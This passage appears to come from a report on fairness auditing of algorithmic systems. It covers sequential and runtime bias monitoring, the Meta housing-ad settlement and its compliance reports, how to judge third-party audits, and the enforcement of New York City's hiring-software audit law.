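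If the tester stops without an alarm, the published procedure allows a single random draw that can still raise one, with a chance that depends on the final stake. A stake of 8 would have a 40 per cent chance. The draw makes the test slightly more sensitive without breaking the 5 per cent limit, but an employer can leave it out, and would struggle to explain to a court that a random draw had decided the result.

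### Auditors with limited access

The betting method needs a stream of decisions, which an outside auditor may not have. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris studied an auditor who can only submit profiles to a system and see its answers in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026). Each request may cost money, so the auditor wants to stop as soon as the result is clear.

After each answer, the auditor compares two explanations of the data, one in which the gap is above the tolerance and one in which it is not:

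evidence = log(highest likelihood with a gap above the tolerance / highest likelihood with a gap within it)

Suppose a lender's system approves 60 of 100 profiles from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and the tolerance is 5 points. The approval rates that best fit the data are 60 and 40 per cent, or 52.5 and 47.5 per cent if the rates must be within the tolerance. The data are 9.7 times as likely under the first pair as under the second, and the evidence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.28. For error rates of 5 per cent, a classical formula sets the boundary for reporting a violation at 2.94, so the auditor continues testing. At the same approval rates, the evidence would reach 3.41 after 150 profiles from each group, and the auditor would report a violation. If the evidence fell below a lower boundary, the auditor would report that the system complies. The betting method cannot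 show compliance, because a low stake does not prove that the system is fair.

The method has weaker guarantees than betting. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the boundaries as working rules and do not claim exact error rates. They assume that the model stays the same during the audit, and the verdict covers only a fixed pool of profiles, not later applicants. Auditing true-positive rates takes more data than auditing selection rates because it requires known outcomes and can use only truly positive profiles.

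In the experiments, the auditor often ran out of requests before reaching a verdict on models with gaps near the tolerance. Seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions could reduce the requests needed to test selection rates, but it did not reliably help with true-positive rates near the tolerance. Scores also measure something slightly different from decisions, since two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates.

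### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the deployed system and updates an estimate of the fairness gap after every decision. A useful monitor also gives a margin of error that remains valid however often someone looks. One simple version, for the selection rate of one group after n applicants, is:

margin = √[ln(2n(n + 1) / permitted error rate) / 2n]

After 1,000 applicants, with an error rate of 5 per cent, the margin of error is 9.4 percentage points if people can check the results at any time, compared with 3.1 points for a single test planned in advance. More refined formulas narrow the difference, but some loss of precision is unavoidable.

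This formula assumes that the monitor has data on every decision and the applicant's group, that applicants are independent of one another, and that the underlying selection rate is constant. The last assumption conflicts with the monitor's purpose, which is to detect change. If the software selected 50 per cent of women for 11 months and 38 per cent in the twelfth, with the same number of applicants each month, the yearly average would still be 49 per cent. A monitor can instead use only the latest 500 applicants, but each new set of 500 is another chance for a false alarm, so the margin has to allow for that too.

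### Late outcomes, small groups and hidden subgroups

If an employer defines a good hire as someone who stays for twelve months, any figure based on that definition describes decisions at least a year old.

Using outcomes as soon as they arrive can make the software look worse than it is, because failures are usually known first. If an employer hires 100 people in March and ten leave by June, the only outcomes known in June are ten failures. The software's apparent precision is then zero, although the other 90 hires may all turn out well. A false gap between groups can also appear if managers record departures faster at the sites where most of one group work. The employer should therefore wait until outcomes are due for a whole month's hires, and monitor selection rates in the meantime. An earlier outcome, such as passing probation, can also give some warning.

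Continuous monitoring offers little for small groups. If five people from a group apply each month, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 300 rounds, or five years, even with the best betting strategy. For a language-model tool, a paired test with changed names is much quicker because the tester can create as many pairs as needed.

A monitor can also miss a problem because the groups it compares are too broad. Suppose software selects 50 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, but only 30 per cent of Black women. A monitor that compares men with women would show no gap. The automatic check that triggered model updates in the Veterans Affairs hospitals study had a similar weakness, because it compared predicted risks with outcomes for all patients together.

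Each subgroup needs its own stake. With ten comparisons, each stake must reach 200 instead of 20 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, so an alarm takes about 1.8 times as long. It is better to follow the few subgroups most likely to suffer harm than every possible combination.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook, produced a rare public series of repeated bias tests on a deployed system. ProPublica had reported in 2016 on potential discrimination in Facebook's advertising. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under that act.

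The government objected to options that let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing audience, and the algorithms that chose which eligible users saw an advertisement. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once, and the court entered the agreement on 27 June. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more closely resemble those eligible to see it.

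*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's own account, gives January 2023 as the launch date for housing advertisements in the United States. Meta added employment and credit advertisements later that year, though the settlement did not require this.

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) works through the auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Advertisements compete on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the user will respond, and a quality score. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, VRS compares its audience so far with the eligible audience, then raises or lowers the bid for later users. It repeats this throughout the campaign. An outside reviewer checked the results every four months.

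#### Variance and coverage

The settlement's main measure is variance, which doesn't have its statistical meaning here. An impression is one display of an advertisement. A group's eligible share is its share of impressions among everyone the advertiser's targeting would allow, and its delivered share is its share of the impressions the advertisement received.

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

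The calculation uses two groups for sex and four for race and ethnicity. Here is an invented example.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 68% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Difference | 8 points | 6 points | 2 points | 0 |

The variance is half of 16, or 8 per cent, which is the share of impressions the platform would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience.

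Coverage is the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a limit. The parties set two limits, 10 and 5 per cent. The advertisement in the example meets the 10 per cent limit, although Black users received 40 per cent fewer impressions than their eligible share. If their share had fallen from 15 to 5 per cent and the other groups had made up the difference, the variance would have been 10 per cent, which still meets that limit. An advertisement can therefore meet the limit even when a small group loses a large part of its share.

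#### The five reports

Meta had to report every four months to a reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) was the first of five reports with the same title. The table gives the results on estimated race and ethnicity for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

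| Period | Date of report | Within 10% variance (required) | Within 5% variance (required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January to 30 April 2023 | 29 June 2023 | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
| May to August 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| September to December 2023 | 1 March 2024 | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
| January to April 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 81.4% (80.1%) | 59.5% (56.8%) |
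| May to August 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

Meta met every target, including those for sex and for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. In the last period, 93.7 per cent of advertisements with at least 300 impressions were within 10 per cent variance by sex; the target was 90.2 per cent. Coverage by race kept improving after the targets stopped rising at the end of 2023.

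Part of the trend could come from a change in what Meta counted. In 2023, the figures covered only advertisements that started and finished within the four months. From 2024, Meta planned to include any that finished in the period, whenever they started.

Outside review also exposed faults in the measurement. Meta estimates each advertisement's eligible audience from a sample of users, which was meant to number 6,000. While Guidehouse, the reviewer, was preparing its March 2024 report, its questions led Meta to discover that a software fault had made some samples too small. In data from late 2023, about 10 per cent of samples had fewer than three-quarters of the requested users. Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024. In June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta had left out some advertisements that belonged to more than one category, such as housing and credit. Guidehouse calculated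 that Meta had met its targets despite both faults.

For the sampling fault, Guidehouse considered a sample of more than 385 users large enough, because it estimates a percentage to within about 5 points. That standard seems weak when one of the limits is a variance of 5 per cent, although an advertisement that ran for several days had a new sample each day.

#### What the figures leave out

Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in all five reports, but this is limited evidence that Meta's figures were right, because Guidehouse calculated its own from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement. It never had live data on individual users. To check the earlier steps, it created fictional users from census names and postal areas and compared its results for them with Meta's. This was a sensible test of the software, but it did not check the real counts that went into it.

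Meta also estimated users' race, based on their surnames and postal areas. It assigned a user to a group if the estimated probability was above 50 per cent, and added random noise to the totals to protect privacy. In Guidehouse's first report, 85.3 per cent of advertisements in the invented data were within 10 per cent variance under Meta's method, compared with 59.5 per cent when Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60 per cent and added no noise. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold as consistent with common practice. The noise probably made Meta look worse on average, since the figure for the invented data was 96.0 per cent with the 50 per cent threshold and no noise. However, Guidehouse noted in its October 2024 report that noise can raise coverage in some cases, such as when many advertisements have few impressions.

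Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, question the measure because it counts impressions, not people. A platform could therefore reduce variance by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few users in an under-served group. The measure can also reward "levelling down". If men and women are equally eligible to see an advertisement that reached 600 men and 400 women, reducing the number of men reached to 400 brings the variance to zero without any more women seeing it.

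Coverage also gives every advertisement the same weight. Suppose 81 advertisements have 1,000 impressions each and 19 have a million each. A platform could meet the 80.1 per cent target by correcting only the 81 small ones, which account for 0.4 per cent of all impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement would permit this, but not that Meta did it.

The researchers also bought real advertisements and ran each one with and without VRS. VRS reduced variance, but advertisements under it reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Advertisers could not see this because Meta did not report how VRS had changed their bids. The researchers then tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost, which suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's design and not from the aim of reducing disparities.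 None of this would have appeared in the compliance reports, since Guidehouse received no information on costs and ran no test advertisements.

The reports are therefore good evidence that Meta, by its own counts, met the agreed targets for nearly two years, but much weaker evidence that more Black or Hispanic users learned about homes.

#### After January 2025

The public series ends with the fifth report. Guidehouse updated that report on 19 December 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The department last updated the page on 21 January 2025, the day after a new administration took office, and lists no later report.

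The settlement continued until 27 June 2026, so the four-month schedule should have produced about five more reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, dated 3 November 2025, has no entry after January 2023 and no sign of an early termination. Neither source shows whether Meta and Guidehouse continued their work without publishing it, or whether Meta kept VRS running after the settlement expired. On 9 July 2026, Meta's terms still separately limited how housing advertisers may target people, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, but those limits do not control which eligible users see an advertisement.

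In December 2026, the most recent result is therefore more than two years old and covers a system that may no longer be in use. An organisation that publishes regular results should state in advance when the series will end, and post a notice if it stops early. Otherwise readers can't tell a missed report from a cancelled programme.

### A plan for a small organisation

Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to a small employer each month. It could follow this plan with a spreadsheet.

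| When | Task |
|---|---|
| Every week | Check that the software's version and cut-off match the dated record |
| Every month | Save the number of applicants and selections for each group, including people of unknown group, and update the stakes |
| After a change listed in the dated record | Run a paired check or a full retest |
| Every year | Run a full test on the year's applicants, then restart the stakes |
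| After an alarm | A named person starts a full test within two weeks, and recruiters read every rejected CV until it is finished |

The employer could keep one stake for sex and one for its largest racial comparison, each with an alarm at 40, so that the total risk of a false alarm is 5 per cent a year. It should match the first man to apply with the first woman, and so on, and carry anyone unmatched over to the next month.

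Updating the stake once a month with the two groups' selection rates, which the method also allows, discards most of the information. With a 10-point gap and the largest permitted bet of 0.5, the stake would grow by 5 per cent a month and take more than five years to reach 20. Updating it with individual pairs and the best bets would take about 15 months.

Fifteen months is a long time to wait for an alarm, and the higher alarm level of 40 makes the wait longer. A stake at this employer would reliably detect only large gaps, such as 20 points, within a year. The weekly check and the tests after known changes are therefore the most important parts of the plan. An employer with 500 applicants a month could rely much more on the stakes.

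Many employers will object to the cost of monitoring, which comes mainly from following up outcomes and investigating alarms. The calculation costs almost nothing, and an employer covered by New York's law already has to supply an auditor with applicants' groups and results. An employer can spend less on follow-up by tracking only selection rates each month and checking outcomes for a yearly sample. A sequential method reduces the cost of investigations, because it limits the risk of a false alarm during the year to 5 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for monthly tests.

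Delay also does harm, in this case to applicants. In the earlier example with 100 women a month, a 10-point gap means about ten women a month miss out on an interview. Finding the gap after four months instead of twelve would spare about 80 women.

Regular monitoring is harder to justify where determining each outcome requires expensive work, such as a doctor reviewing a patient's notes, or where very few people apply. An employer that hires five people a year would learn almost nothing from monthly monitoring. It would do better to check the system's version and cut-off before each round of hiring, and ask the vendor for a recent test on the same kind of job.

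## Judging a bias test done by someone else

A small employer that gets a recent test from its vendor still has to decide what the result proves, as do regulators, journalists and applicants reading a published audit. They usually can't rerun the test, so they have to judge it by what the tester disclosed.

### Six questions to ask

1. **Is this the system now in use?** Look for the version and the cut-off, and ask whether either has changed since the test.
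2. **Are these its own users?** Look for the employer, the job and the place. A vendor's pooled figures may include few of the employer's own applicants, or none.
3. **Is the period recent?** Go by the dates of the data, not the date of the report.
4. **What is missing?** Compare the number of people of unknown group with the size of the smallest group, and check that the tables add up.
5. **Who chose the data and the measure?** Find out whether they chose before or after seeing results.
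6. **What would have counted as failure?** If nobody set a tolerance in advance, "passed" has no fixed meaning.

HackerRank's 2024 report on its plagiarism detector, which the audit firm BABL AI reviewed, shows how the questions work on a real audit.

| Question | What the report contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| System in use | A test of the detector run on 10 May 2023 | A buyer must ask HackerRank what has changed since |
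| Own users | Data from a vendor, not from one employer | The result may not hold for a particular employer's applicants |
| Period | Data from November 2022 to February 2023; auditor's signature on 22 July 2024 | The result describes a single winter |
| Missing data | Race and sex guessed from names; no race for 1,053 people; 1,070 Black applicants in total, but 807 Black men and 807 Black women | The men and women add up to 544 more than the total, so at least one figure is wrong |
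| Who chose | HackerRank ran the test, and the auditor then gave an opinion on it | The auditor was judging a test that its client had already run |
| Failure | The auditor passed it | A pass did not require applicants' own answers about race, or consistent totals |

The two later dates matter because of New York's one-year limit. The year ended ten weeks before the auditor signed if it started with the test, but ran until July 2025 if it started with the signature. By then, the newest data were almost 29 months old.

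The report shows that HackerRank used software to guess which group each applicant belonged to, then compared results across those groups, and that an outside firm accepted the comparison. The report is not good evidence that the detector treated Black and White applicants alike, even in early 2023. It also can't show whether the detector wrongly flagged one group more often, because that would require knowing who had really copied.

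### How a favourable result can mislead without false numbers

An employer can choose which period a bias test covers after seeing the results. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50 per cent for men and 36 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.72, and 100 men and 100 women apply each quarter. By chance, the measured ratio will reach the passing mark of 0.80 in about 26 per cent of quarters. An employer that can pick from four quarters has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

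The choice of cut-off can make an even larger difference. In the earlier example with 1,000 people from each group, the lowest impact ratio is 0.98 if everyone who scores 0.4 or more is selected, but 0.15 if the cut-off is 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found audit reports that gave results for the same tool and data at several cut-offs. That is better than giving results for only one, but a reader still needs to know which cut-off the employer uses.

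The tester also decides which outcome to count. Suppose a plagiarism detector flags 2 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B. Members of group B are four times as likely to be flagged, but if the tester counts not being flagged as the favourable outcome, the rates are 98 and 92 per cent and the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold.

Sometimes a company describes a sound test misleadingly. Because New York's law has no pass mark, "compliant with Local Law 144" means only that the company followed the required procedure, not that its tool is fair. News reports confused compliance with fairness from the start. Gerchick and colleagues quote one from 2023 that said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

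Researchers found similar claims from companies and auditors. One audit that relied entirely on test data included a dashboard that used green, yellow and red, and every result for the tool was green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

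Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" standards, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit by this firm that reported a failure.

A public record of only passes doesn't prove that the firm's standards were too low. Its clients may have fixed their tools before the final report, or chosen not to publish the failures. If the firm had failed a third of the tools it examined and clients had published only the passes, the public record would look the same. A buyer can ask the auditor how many audits it has completed and how many tools failed, which the auditor can answer without naming clients.

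### Who pays and who grants access

In New York, the employer or its vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the company or the result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Gerchick and colleagues found that almost every 2024 follow-up report had the same auditor as the 2023 report. Three firms produced 56 per cent of the reports. Keeping the same auditor makes results easier to compare, so it isn't a bad sign in itself, but it gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

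A company's payment to its auditor matters less if safeguards protect the auditor's independence, as in two earlier examples. Pymetrics paid its academic auditors before they delivered their findings, and the Justice Department had to consent to Meta's choice of reviewer. A New York employer needs no one's consent to its choice of auditor, and could try several until one gave a favourable opinion.

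Access may be a bigger problem than payment. The legal duty falls on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors about the New York regime. Gerchick and colleagues report that those auditors often had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. The auditors also worried that the law was vague enough to let bad actors cherry-pick. Published audits rarely state what access the auditor had, so a reader usually can't tell whether the auditor tested the tool or only checked a spreadsheet.

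Even an auditor with full access has to decide what to examine. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York's rules don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, and recruiters then interview 40 of the recommended White applicants and 25 of the recommended Black applicants. The tool's impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.63.

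Some auditors want broader audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have published New York audits, treats the ratios as a minimum. It adds checks on how the organisation controls the risk of disparate impact and decides which harms to address first. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the law's problems. Both work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software to automate these audits. Auditors would earn more from broader audits, but Gerchick and colleagues, who work for a civil-liberties group and universities, reached similar conclusions.

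### How few employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits the way a job applicant might (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

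| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. But published audits were also scarce beyond this sample. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that Groves and colleagues counted only 19 in the law's first six months.

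The missing audits do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. A company with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have hidden the audit somewhere obscure, or never have done one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, although it still used them elsewhere.

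Because some audits are missing, the published ones could also make the tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

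Suppose 100 tools pass the four-fifths rule and 100 fail. If employers publish 30 of the passing audits and 5 of the failing ones, 86 per cent of published audits will show a pass, although only half the tools pass. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a failing audit, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for breaking New York's law. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases has reduced the risk of a lawsuit, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

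Unfavourable results do get published. In the larger collection of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because each report contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports in Wright and colleagues' study averaged about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio that low.

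### What the city did about it

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the City Council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the agency had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed, and few complaints since. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

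Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review gives good reason not to treat the lack of complaints as a sign of compliance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about screening software if nobody told them it was used.

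The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These are not proven violations, and one company could account for several. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although it had arranged to get technical help from that office.

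The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the agency was checking companies that had at least tried to comply. Neither count covers employers that should have published an audit but did not.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to investigate why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all the possible violations in the report. This account of the response comes from Timko and Schmidt, who work for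 DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026 and has been much more aggressive about enforcement in general. In its first weeks under him, the agency sued a delivery app over couriers' pay and announced a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms. It also publicised a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job-seekers illegal fees. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes these cases but mentions none under the hiring-software law.

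In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. By October, Levine had outlined an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale reported in November that the agency also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division.

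These changes make fines more likely, but it is unclear whether the agency has yet fined anyone over a bias audit. The agency's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has instructions for filing a complaint but no list of enforcement actions or collection of audits. For now, a regulator may not have checked an audit even if the law required it.

### Are weak audits better than none?

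Point-in-time tests may be worth requiring even when they are this weak. Before July 2023, applicants had almost no public figures on how hiring tools treated different groups. The law produced at least 116 sets of results in 16 months, and more than half contained a ratio that an applicant's lawyer might ask about. The Comptroller could find 17 possible violations only because there were published documents to examine. A first test also provides a baseline for later ones.

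An audit with full counts is useful evidence about one tool over one period, and such evidence would probably not exist without the law. The audits are much less useful as a baseline, because follow-ups are often missing or hard to compare with the first report. The published audits also can't serve as a baseline for the whole city, because employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

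Weak audits can also do harm if people trust them too much. An applicant who reads that a tool "passed" may wrongly believe that someone has ruled out discrimination, whereas if she had found no audit, she would know that she had no information. This is a good reason to control how companies describe their results. Gerchick and colleagues propose published guidelines for when an auditor may reach an overall verdict, so readers could at least look up what "passed" means.

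Connecticut's new law, SB5, borrows from New York's but requires written notices instead of audits from October 2027, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Employers will have to disclose the tool's trade name, its purpose and the data it uses, and courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. Applicants should therefore find it easier to learn that an employer is using a tool to assess them, but they will have no right to see how it treats different groups.

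New York could fix the worst weakness of its audits by requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a violation. But registration would not help when an employer decides for itself that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the city would also need a definition that lets outsiders check whether a tool is covered.
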